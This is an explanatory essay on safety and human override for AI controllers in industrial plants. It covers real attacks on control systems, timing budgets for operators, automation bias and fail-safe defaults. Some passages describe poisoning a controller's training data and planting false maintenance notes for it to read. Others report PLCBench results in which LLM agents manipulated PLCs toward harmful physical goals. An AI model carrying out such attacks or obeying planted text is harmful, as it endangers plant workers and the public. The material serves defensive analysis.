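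Corrupted training data takes longer to cause harm. If an attacker deleted the plant records in which a high level ended in a shutdown, the next version of the controller would learn too little about that danger. The delay would make the cause hard to trace, and a supplier that sends one update to many plants would spread the fault to all of them. A digital signature shows that an update came from the supplier unaltered, but the supplier may have unknowingly trained the model on corrupted data. Simulator tests may also miss behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The plant can limit the harm by trying each update on one tank first and keeping the previous version. It should never update the protection layer from the same source.

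An attacker on the line to the valve can send the command "fully open" without deceiving the AI. A more accurate model does not prevent this. A safety filter helps only if it sits between the attacker and the valve. If the attacker blocks commands instead of forging them, the spring closes the inlet.

Conventional controllers are just as vulnerable as AI controllers to forged measurements, changed set points and forged commands. But an attacker can also influence an AI controller through the text it reads and the data used to train it. The owner cannot simply block these routes, because a controller that uses the maintenance log has to receive it, and the supplier needs plant records to improve the model.

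### Attacks on real plants

Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid, and the recent attacks on Polish and US sites were attacks on equipment running conventional programs, not AI controllers. They are evidence of what intruders do once they reach a control interface, not of how learned components fail.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. By the usual account, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while replaying recordings of normal readings, so the operators did not know that they had lost control or that their displays were false. A human override is of little use in such an attack, because the operators see no reason to use it.

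On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies, and the operators could see that something was wrong. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official US account, relies on interviews with staff because the investigators could not review the technical evidence independently. Several attackers operated circuit breakers through ordinary remote-access software, and the companies believe the group had obtained legitimate passwords beforehand. The attackers also erased some computers, including operator displays in at least one case, damaged devices that connected substation equipment to the network, and scheduled the servers' backup power to disconnect. The investigators concluded that these further steps were an attempt to slow recovery.

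*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the electricity industry's information-sharing centre E-ISAC, explains that the attackers caused the outages by using the control system much as an operator would, not with malware. The electricity companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours, but were still operating under constraints two months later. The attackers had to reach the breakers, displays and backup power separately, whereas an account on a combined controller could have given them access to several of these at once.

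The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber incident team, describes attacks on at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms. The attackers disabled the devices through which grid companies monitored and controlled the farms' substations, erased some local displays, and in two cases disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them. The farms kept generating electricity, but CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid. The farms' small share of the supply therefore limited the possible harm more than any barrier inside them did.

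A smaller heat-and-power plant, which supplied about 50,000 residents, lost the use of equipment the same morning. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers stopped several programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run most conventional control programs. They also set passwords that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming the controllers. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, with the attackers still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading the programs from backups. No customer lost heat or electricity.

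The company first blamed the shutdown on engineers who were doing maintenance that day. With an AI controller, staff could also have blamed a mistake by the model, and might have taken even longer to suspect an attack. Resetting the controllers to recover also erased logs that investigators could have used.

The US case involves PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (April 2026), by the FBI and six other agencies, warned of attacks on government, water and energy sites. The attackers changed control programs and falsified data on operators' displays, and a few sites suffered disruption and financial loss. An update on 22 July added that the changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators.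 At one site, the altered program kept the logic that downstream equipment needed but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operation.

The disabled shutdown logic was evidently part of the PLCs' own programs, so it was not strictly a protection layer. An attacker could not have reached a level switch with its own wire and valve, but a network connection can expose even dedicated safety equipment, as a 2017 attack on a plant's safety system showed.

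| Attack | Display | Control | Override | Protection | What ended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Erased on some systems | Attackers operated the breakers | Remote control lost, manual operation still possible | No loss reported | Manual operation |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Grid companies lost their view, some local screens erased | Remote control lost | Remote intervention lost | Relays disabled in two cases | Generation never stopped |
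| Smaller Polish heat-and-power plant, 2025 | No loss reported | PLCs stopped | Staff locked out until they reset the PLCs | No loss reported | Reset and backups |
| US sites, 2026 | Falsified | Programs altered | Weakened, because operators got no warning | Shutdown and alarm logic disabled | Not reported |

The recoveries in Ukraine and at the Polish heat-and-power plant depended on something the attackers had not destroyed. The tank's owner would likewise need a valve that people can close by hand and a clean copy of whatever runs the controller. The FBI and its partners warn that a backup may contain malicious logic, and advise comparing the running program with a version known to be good. That comparison detects a swapped model file but not corruption introduced during training, which would be in every copy of that version. It is therefore safer to restore a conventional controller first.

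The advice CISA drew from Ukraine applies unchanged to AI controllers. Emergency plans should assume that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". A plan does not meet that standard if it relies on the AI controller to diagnose the problem or give the operator access.

### AI agents as attackers

Turning access to a controller into physical harm used to require extensive preparation specific to the target. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can now do this work themselves. The researchers tested five large language models on four commercial PLCs, each connected in turn to four simulated processes, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 240 runs. The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited feedback from the plant. It did not receive the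 control program or a list of which stored values controlled what. Each run lasted at most an hour and 100 actions, and the researchers judged success from independent records rather than the agent's account.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's control service | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that affects the process | 137 |
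| Caused an abnormal condition lasting 5 seconds | 115 |
| Achieved the full harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%, but GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other models succeeded in 5 to 15. Nearly all failures came either at the start, when agents could not communicate with an unfamiliar PLC, or at the end, when they could not keep the process in the harmful state. In these deliberately open laboratory set-ups, an agent that could read from the controller could nearly always change the process too.

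Zhou and colleagues argue that unfamiliar PLC protocols slow attackers but don't provide lasting protection. When the researchers replaced the four makers' different interfaces with one common interface, all 60 runs reached a value that affected the process. Keeping the process in a harmful state was harder, though more detailed process data helped. In matched tests on two of the PLCs, agents with this data achieved the full goal in 64% of the runs in which they had changed a relevant value, compared with 44% for agents without it.

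One of the simulated processes closely resembles the example tank. The harmful goal was to hold the level above 85% of capacity for 30 seconds, while the control program forced the level down at 90%. On a 10 m tank, these levels are 8.5 m and 9 m. The agents achieved the goal in 25 of the 34 runs in which they changed a relevant value. They often removed much of the safety margin, but this does not mean that they made a tank overflow. The program that forced the level down ran on the PLC under attack, so the result is not evidence against a separately wired level switch. It does show that an attacker can hold the level just below a 9 m limit.

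The laboratory and field evidence are both incomplete. The agents in PLCBench started with network access, which real attackers first have to gain, and no operators tried to stop them. The plants were simulations, and the researchers did not test the defences they propose. In the field, people carried out the attacks after long preparation. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers explored the network for about a week beforehand, and staff limited the effects once the attack began.

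PLCBench also used AI as the attacker and conventional programs as the controllers. It therefore suggests that attackers who reach a control interface may be able to cause physical effects more often, and with less expertise, than they used to. Measuring how much an AI controller adds to the danger would require running the same attacks against a learned controller and a conventional one with equal authority. The nearest evidence about AI as the target comes from robots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have induced robots driven by language models to act harmfully in tests.

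### Whether a well-segmented network is enough

A plant's security manager could argue that good network design already contains these risks. Segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them, so an intruder on the office network cannot reach the valve. Past incidents support this argument. The US attackers used PLCs that should not have been on the internet. The Polish wind and solar farms allowed remote logins without a second proof of identity, and many devices still had default passwords. Where a local display had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to get in. At a much larger Polish heat-and-power plant, security software stopped malware that had begun overwriting data on more than 100 computers. Better basic security would have prevented much of the harm, with or without AI.

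The Polish attacks also show how segmentation can fail. Many of the farms had separate network zones, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the separation. CERT Polska points out that even without an account that could enter every zone, the attackers could have changed the device's settings to give themselves equivalent access. For the tank, the comparable device is the AI controller, because it manages network access. An intruder who takes it over can remove the boundaries between zones.

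The attackers took a less obvious route into the smaller heat-and-power plant. They entered through a wind farm and crossed a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The grid company had required a restricted serial link for its own communications with the wind farm, and the farm complied, but nobody had set requirements for the mobile router's administration page.

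The FBI and its partners listed private mobile networks in their July update as one way to isolate equipment from the internet. Less than three weeks later, CERT Polska advised plants that cannot check such a network's security to trust it no more than the internet. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since a private network is still better than an open connection. But a plant that uses someone else's network cannot count it as a barrier without checking how the owner has set it up.

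Segmentation is also weak against harmful data that arrives through permitted channels. A correctly configured firewall can pass a forged maintenance note or a corrupted model update because it is set to allow that kind of traffic. Segmentation therefore works best for a controller that takes a few measurements and never changes, and less well for one that reads text and receives regular updates. Segmentation makes an intrusion less likely, but the harm from a successful one still depends on the equipment's limits.

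### Permissions, one-way links and physical limits

Limited permissions reduce what an attacker can do with a stolen account, but the attacker can still misuse the permissions it has. If the tank's target level is capped at 8 m, the attacker can hold it at 8 m all week, or stop production by keeping the inlet shut. The cap also has to run on equipment that the AI controller cannot reconfigure, or the attacker can remove it before setting a higher target.

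A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. CISA recommends it for remote monitoring and warns against relying on "read only" settings in software, which an attacker may be able to change. The tank could send its level readings to the supplier through a diode, and nobody could send a command back along that link. But operators must still be able to change the set point, and the supplier must be able to deliver updates. If a technician brings in an update on a memory stick, a corrupted model can get in without crossing the diode. The outgoing data also needs protection, even when the link is secure, because it can help an attacker. PLCBench found that agents with detailed process data did more harm once they could also change values.

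Hard physical limits work even when an attacker controls every computer. A narrower inlet pipe that halved the maximum flow would increase the time the level takes to rise from 6 m to overflow from 200 seconds to 400, and no command could widen the pipe. It would also slow filling on ordinary days. An overflow pipe into a sealed basin would prevent a spill until the basin filled, provided the pipe could carry at least the maximum inflow.

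The US agencies recommend another physical control, a switch on some PLCs that prevents remote changes to the program when it is in the "run" position. Staff have to check the program before locking it, because the switch also preserves any malicious code already there. A switch that locks only the program may not stop attacks like those in PLCBench, where the agents changed values that the running program used and did not replace the program itself. The equivalent for an AI controller would be a switch that blocks model updates, which would keep out a corrupted update but not a forged measurement or a false maintenance note.

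Physical limits don't prevent damage done within them. An attacker could open and close the inlet valve until it wore out without the level reaching 9 m. A counter wired to the valve could stop it after, say, 20 movements in an hour, but only if an engineer had anticipated that attack. Stopping an attack that nobody anticipated depends on someone noticing that the tank is behaving oddly.

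## Whether a person can step in in time

The operator has to notice that the tank is behaving oddly, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and act, and then the valve has to finish moving. A person can be the safeguard only if all of this fits within the process safety time.

### The operator's time budget

Suppose an alarm sounds at 8.8 m and the protection layer trips at 9.4 m, the level calculated earlier from the equipment's response time. The operator's job is to shut the inlet before the trip has to. If the level rises at *r* metres a second and the inlet valve takes 20 seconds to close, the time left for the person is

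$$t = \frac{9.4 - 8.8}{r} - 20\ \text{seconds}$$

At the maximum rate of 2 cm a second, the level covers the 0.6 m in 30 seconds, so the operator has 10 seconds. At 0.1 cm a second, it takes 10 minutes, and the operator has 9 minutes and 40 seconds. These figures are illustrative, like the others for the tank.

In ten seconds, an operator already at the desk can hear the alarm and press a button, but has no time to check whether the sensor is faulty or ask a colleague working near the tank. The operator is there to make that kind of judgement, and a level switch can trigger the same response more reliably.

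Sounding the alarm earlier does not solve the problem. To give the operator five minutes before the trip at the maximum rate, the alarm would have to be set 6 m below the trip level, at 3.4 m. The normal target level is 6 m, so the alarm would sound constantly during normal operation.

### When process plants count on an operator

Process engineers have rules for when an operator's response to an alarm may count as a safeguard in their risk calculations. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) set out their consultancy's version in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. The operator has to finish within a maximum allowable response time, which should usually be at most half the process safety time. That limit should also be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 minutes if somebody has to go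 out into the plant.

The time to notice, decide and act must total less than this maximum. For the decision alone, Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes when the alarm is unambiguous and the process simple, and 10 minutes when the operator has to diagnose a fault in a complex process. The 10-minute figure comes from older work on nuclear control rooms, which estimated a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and a 99% chance after 40.

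When the tank fills at its maximum rate, it overflows 60 seconds after the alarm, so the operator's response can't be counted as a safeguard. At 0.1 cm a second, it overflows after 20 minutes, and the operator has half that time, 10 minutes, before the trip. If noticing the alarm takes 30 seconds, deciding what to do takes 5 minutes, and acting and closing the valve takes another minute, the total of 6.5 minutes is short enough. But if the operator first has to work out why the AI controller is misbehaving, the 10 minutes needed for a complex diagnosis take up all the available time. The written instruction should therefore be to close the inlet first and investigate afterwards.

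The rules for fuel tanks are similar or stricter. Emerson's *The Complete Guide to API 2350, 5th Ed*, a supplier's guide to the American Petroleum Institute's standard on preventing overfills, gives default response times of 15 minutes for tanks with an independent alarm and up to 60 minutes for tanks with no automatic gauge. Owners may use shorter times only after validating them. In the UK, a joint group of industry and regulators wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot. The document's worked example gives the operator 5 minutes to respond to the alarm on a tank whose level rises 4 cm a minute.

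Even when operators have enough time, their response is usually assumed to fail at least one time in ten. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies gave alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others assumed they cut it by a factor of 100. The UK group rules out a factor of 100 for any safety function that includes an operator.

A factor of ten is still worth having. In the earlier calculation, the AI controller made 0.1 dangerous errors a year and the protection layer failed on one demand in 100. Adding an operator who fails once in ten times gives

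$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001\ \text{accidents a year}$$

or one in 10,000 years instead of one in 1,000. This holds only for slow rises, and only if the operator's part is independent of the other two. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment that the operator uses as one function. If the AI controller supplies the alarm or relays the operator's command, its own error could disable the response.

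The rule from Bridges and colleagues that bears most directly on the case for human override is that a response cannot count as a protection layer if it requires diagnosing a novel fault. Yet supporters of override want a person in charge largely because people can reason about situations that nobody designed for. The two positions are compatible, because a person may well rescue a plant from an unforeseen fault, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability beforehand.

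Bridges and colleagues also report 98 timed drills at three companies, covering 12 alarms. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed. By the statistics used earlier for the protection layer, that record is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. But each drill began when a staff member handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm. Even during the fastest average response, the level in the example tank could rise by more than 2.6 m.

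### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars, usually in simulators. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies. Drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they had a phone or tablet in their hands, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

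The average takeover time in a study reflects how much urgency the experimenters created. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) let 26 drivers in a simulator take back control when they felt ready, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who allows only for the average would give the slowest drivers too little time to take over.

Reaction speed is also a poor measure of success. Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given the shorter warning reacted sooner but handled the manoeuvre worse.

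The drivers' average of 2.7 seconds is too generous a guide to whether the tank's operator could step in within 10. A driver who looks up can see the road and already knows what the brake does, while the operator sees numbers on a screen, one of which may be false. The driving studies are better evidence of how widely people differ than of how many seconds a control-room operator needs.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

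Takeover experiments usually begin with a warning. But when an AI controller fails without triggering an alarm, the operator has to notice the failure unaided, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, are the classic evidence that people watching for rare signals soon begin to miss more of them. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps for two hours and to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about one signal in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. These signals came roughly two dozen times an hour, so an operator waiting for a dangerous error that occurs once in ten years has far less to hold their attention.

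Reliable automation can make people less likely to notice when they need to step in. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simulated flying task in which they steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied during the session, but only 33% when it stayed constant. They caught nearly all the faults when watching the gauges was their only job.

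It is better to have a simple device monitor for the known dangers and alert the operator when it finds one than to have a person watch for them constantly. The last result suggests giving one person no other duties, but few plants would pay for that, and Mackworth's volunteers missed signals even though watching was their only job.

### Accepting wrong advice

An operator who approves each action doesn't have to wait for a rare event, but may rely on the automation even when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight with gauges that they knew to be accurate. Half also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted,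 the students followed it in about 65% of cases.

The information needed to reject the advice was on the screen throughout, so a second gauge on the tank will not help an operator who has stopped looking at it. Students have less experience and less at stake than operators, and the size of the effect may well differ in a plant. But as in the monitoring experiments, people check less when something else appears to be checking for them.

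*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that someone who knows a colleague will check the work may take less care over it. The UK guidance gives no credit for a check unless there is a reason to expect the checker to catch what the first person missed. An operator who approves an AI controller's proposals using only the controller's data does not meet this condition. If the level signal reads 2.5 m too low, the error that leads the controller to propose adding liquid will also make the proposal look sensible to the operator.

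Recent control-room experiments have begun to test AI support directly. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025) studied 47 people handling faults in a simulated chemical plant and reported that an AI support system lowered their perceived workload and improved their situational awareness. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a larger comparison with four groups of 23 people. The baseline group had no system for prioritizing alarms, while the most fully supported group had an AI decision-support system. Most participants were chemical engineering students, with a mean age of 25, so the experiment resembles a plant staffed by beginners, who have the most to gain from advice but are perhaps the least able to tell when it is wrong.

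Neither experiment could reproduce years of working beside a system that is nearly always right. Reliance develops with use, so *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) makes recommendations for experiments in which people use the same algorithm many times. Participants in a simulator also know that something is likely to go wrong. Nobody gets hurt if they fail, nobody will blame them for halting production, and they are rarely at the end of a night shift. These differences mostly make people perform better in a simulator than they would in a plant, although an experienced operator who knows the equipment well could do better than a student.

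### Bainbridge's ironies

"Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why these problems tend to occur together. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and the skills they need to take over fade because the automation now does the work that kept those skills fresh.

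An operator who adjusts the tank's inlet by hand every day knows how the level responds, how long it takes to settle and which noises the valve makes. After five years of AI control, the same operator is more senior but has hardly any recent practice. The AI controller hands over only when something is unusual, so the operator's first manual operation in years is also difficult. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants benefited from operators who had learned to run them manually, and that later generations would not have that background.

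She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in operator training. That is a problem for a company that bought an AI controller partly to save on staff.

Later evidence mostly supports her, but it also shows that skills fade unevenly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they reported little practice. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that the tank's operators will remember how to turn the valve for longer than they remember how to recognise a false level reading.

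The most direct evidence on whether using AI weakens manual skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI to help find growths that can become cancerous. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, much sooner than most plants would think to check for it. CISA and its partners list the same loss of skill among the risks of AI in OT, but cite no measurements of it.

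### Three accidents

Accidents usually combine several of the weaknesses that experiments isolate one at a time. Investigators can establish what the person knew and what the machine was doing at each moment.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road at night. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid needless stops, and relied on the operator to act during that second. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving. The operator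 had been looking at a phone and received an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It blamed the operator's distraction and Uber's failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Uber's mistake was to restrain the automatic protection because an operator was there, although the operator could not be relied on to watch. Delaying the tank's trip to give a plant operator a chance to act first would be the same mistake.

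Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could override the software with a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the part of the tail it was moving. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond quickly. An NTSB review in 2019 found that Boeing's simulator tests of that assumption left out the other warnings the failed sensor would set off. The real crews had to find the cause while the control column vibrated and the speed and altitude readings conflicted.

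The override worked once, the day before the first crash, when another crew on the same aircraft met the same fault and used the switches with the help of an additional pilot travelling in the cockpit. The pilots in the second crash also used the switches, but the aircraft was soon flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. An override therefore works only for a limited time, and designers should test it with every alarm that the fault would trigger.

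Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when their readings no longer agreed. French accident investigators found that one pilot then raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

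The crew had four minutes, which is a long time in aviation, and the airspeed readings recovered within about one. But they didn't understand the situation, because the autopilot had disconnected suddenly, at night, when the instruments were least trustworthy. An AI controller for the tank would do much the same if it handed over whenever its level sensor became unreliable. If it closed the inlet before handing over, the level would no longer be rising when the operator took control.

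### Giving people more time

Supporters of human override can reply that these are failures of design. Their strongest argument is that designers can change the equipment to give the operator more time. Suppose the tank has two inlet pipes, and a float valve shuts the large one at 8 m. The small one can raise the level by only 0.1 cm a second. As long as the float valve works, the operator then has at least 10 minutes between the alarm and the trip, whatever the AI controller commands. Filling is slower near the top, where the rise from 8 m to 8.8 m takes over 13 minutes instead of 40 seconds, but this would rarely matter on a tank that normally stays at 6 m.

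Better displays shorten the first steps. A countdown to the trip, for example, saves the operator from working out the rate of rise. An alarm can also sound when the inlet's position contradicts the target level, before the tank reaches the usual alarm height. If the target is 6 m and the inlet is fully open at 6.5 m, a simple device can raise the alarm at once, which leaves 145 seconds before the trip at the maximum rate instead of 30. This is still below the five-minute minimum, and each additional alarm brings more false ones. CISA and its partners warn that mistaken alarms from AI distract operators and lead to further errors. Emerson notes that, in past tank overfills, operators often disbelieved working alarms because the instruments had been wrong before.

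Drills address the loss of skill, and the calculation that Bridges and colleagues use gives an idea of how many a plant needs. It starts from a lowest error probability of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for the conditions and for practice. If an operator performs or rehearses the response *n* times a year, the practice factor is

$$\left(\frac{250}{n}\right)^{0.6} + 0.4\left(\frac{n}{1000}\right)^2$$

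With one drill a year and everything else ideal, the operator fails about 2% of the time. Slight fatigue, which the consultancy regards as normal in the industry, doubles that rate, and barely adequate time multiplies it by a further ten, to about 44%. With monthly practice, the same tired and hurried operator fails just under 10% of the time, which is barely good enough to count. The formula is the consultancy's own, so the exact values are not very reliable, but it shows that a yearly drill cannot compensate for a shortage of time.

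Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. On the tank, they could do this at 5 m, where a mistake is harmless. The plant should also sound the alarm without warning and time the response from that moment, to test whether people notice it.

Requiring approval only for decisions that can wait addresses both the time limit and the habit of accepting advice. An operator who has to approve a valve movement every two minutes makes 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and will soon approve them without looking. With two or three decisions a day, the operator has time to read the separate gauge and ask the technician what changed overnight.

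### Which decisions can depend on a person

On this evidence, a plant can rely on a person when there are several minutes to respond, a clear signal that something needs attention, information from outside the AI, and a response that the person has practised. For the tank, that gives the following division:

| Decision | Time available | Who should be relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Close the inlet when the level rises 2 cm a second | 10 seconds | The automatic trip |
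| Close the inlet when it rises 0.1 cm a second | Nearly 10 minutes | The operator, with the trip in reserve |
| Raise the target from 6 m to 7 m | Hours | The operator, using the separate gauge |
| Install a new version of the model | Days | An engineer, after tests |
| Restart after a trip | As long as the inlet stays shut | The operator |
| Notice that the controller is slowly getting worse | Weeks, but with no clear signal | An automatic comparison that alerts an engineer |

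The last row shows that more time does not always help people step in. If a controller lets the level drift a little higher each week, staff have plenty of time but no particular moment at which to act. People are good at investigating such a change once something draws their attention to it.

Even where the table assigns the decision to the trip, engineers should keep the operator's stop button, provided that stopping is itself safe. An operator may happen to be watching and see a leak that no sensor covers. Engineers should leave that possibility out of their risk calculation.

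## Whether there is a safe state to fall back to

The tank's stop button works because closing the inlet harms nobody. Many other systems have no harmless way to stop, and a fail-safe default that shuts them down can cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

| System | How it could stop | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Close the inlet | The level stops rising, and the plant can stay that way overnight |
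| Train | Brake | The train stands still, and signals hold back the trains behind it |
| Aircraft in flight | Shut down the engines | The aircraft glides down and has to land wherever it can |
| Ventilator | Stop pumping air | A patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes |
| Power grid | Disconnect everything | Hospitals depend on emergency generators, and restarting can take most of a day |

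A train can usually fall back to a safe state by stopping. On many trains, air pressure keeps the brakes released, so a burst pipe brings the train to a halt. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) describes the stopped train and the signal at danger as the conservative states that railway fail-safe design aims for. But a train that catches fire in a tunnel should usually keep going until it is outside, where passengers can get away from the smoke.

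The tank's safe state also depends on what is connected to it. Suppose the liquid cools a chemical reactor next door, and the outflow lowers the level by 0.5 cm a second when the inlet is shut. Starting from 6 m, the tank is empty after 20 minutes and the reactor begins to overheat. Closing the inlet still prevents a spill, but now it only buys time. (These figures are illustrative.)

### Systems that have to keep working

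A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. A twin-engine airliner is fail-operational when one engine fails, because it can fly to an airport on the other. Graceful degradation means dropping less important functions so that the vital ones keep working. A ventilator degrades gracefully if it stops adjusting itself to the patient but still delivers a fixed number of breaths a minute.

A system can combine these methods with a fail-safe default. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the Large Hadron Collider and its experiments, explains that spare and dissimilar parts can keep a protective function available after one part fails. If the system can no longer guarantee protection, fail-safe logic withdraws permission to run, which is possible for a particle accelerator but not for an aircraft in flight.

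Keeping a machine running after a fault takes more equipment than stopping it. Two computers that check each other can stop a machine safely when their outputs differ, without identifying which is wrong. To keep the machine running, the system has to identify the faulty computer, usually by adding a third and taking a majority vote. Three copies of the same neural network would not help much, since they would tend to make the same mistake.

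*Beyond Fail-Safe* (Bhanot, 2026) describes a simple way to manage degradation in machines controlled by a neural network. Ordinary software outside the network keeps a fault score. In the paper's sample program for a driverless car, the score rises by 1.5 for every second that a sensor reports a fault and falls by 1 for every second that it doesn't. At 3, the car enters a degraded mode, which might cap its speed at 35 mph and double its following distance. At 6, it pulls over and stops. If a plastic bag covers the sensor for three seconds, the car slows down after two seconds and returns to normal five seconds after the bag blows away. If a stone breaks the sensor, the car starts to pull over after four seconds.

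The score keeps a brief disturbance from causing an emergency stop, but it also delays the response to a real fault. At 65 mph, a car covers about 58 m in the two seconds before it starts to slow. The sample program also lets the car resume driving by itself once the score falls. A real design shouldn't allow that after an emergency stop, because a damaged sensor can start reporting again without being reliable.

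### Choosing the default

To choose a default, a designer can list the ways the system might fail and work out what harm each possible default would do in each case. For example, if the AI controller for the tank that cools a reactor stops sending commands when the level is at 6 m, the valve could close, stay where it was, or move to a small fixed opening that replaces the normal outflow of 0.5 cm a second.

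| Situation when the AI controller stops | Valve closes | Valve stays where it was | Valve moves to the small opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet working | Reactor loses cooling after 20 minutes | Level may rise or fall, depending on the last command | Level stays near 6 m |
| Outlet blocked | No spill | Overflow in as little as 200 seconds | Overflow after about 13 minutes |

The small opening is the best choice because it keeps the reactor cool in the more likely case. If the outlet is blocked, it leaves enough time for an operator to respond and for the protection layer to act if the operator doesn't. Closing the valve is still better for the original tank because that tank cools nothing.

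The list also has to include cases where the controller misjudges its own situation. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car also hit her, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 m), dragging her. She was seriously injured.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical cause and published its main findings. The car had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before the other driver hit her. It then misclassified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. According to the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software that November because it could make a car try to pull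 over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

Pulling over is a reasonable default for a car with a failing sensor, since it clears the lane. After a collision, it is safe only if nobody is under or in front of the car. Suppose, for illustration, that pulling over does no harm when the way is clear and 1,000 units of harm when a person is there, while stopping in the lane does 2 units on average through delays and further collisions. Stopping is then the better default whenever the probability that a person is there exceeds

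$$\frac{2}{1000} = 0.2\%$$

Software can rarely classify a car's surroundings with that much confidence just after a collision. On a motorway, where following traffic may hit a stationary car at high speed, stopping would do more harm, so the threshold would be higher. The calculation shows why the software should need strong evidence before it moves the car after a collision, and why it should stop when the classification is uncertain.

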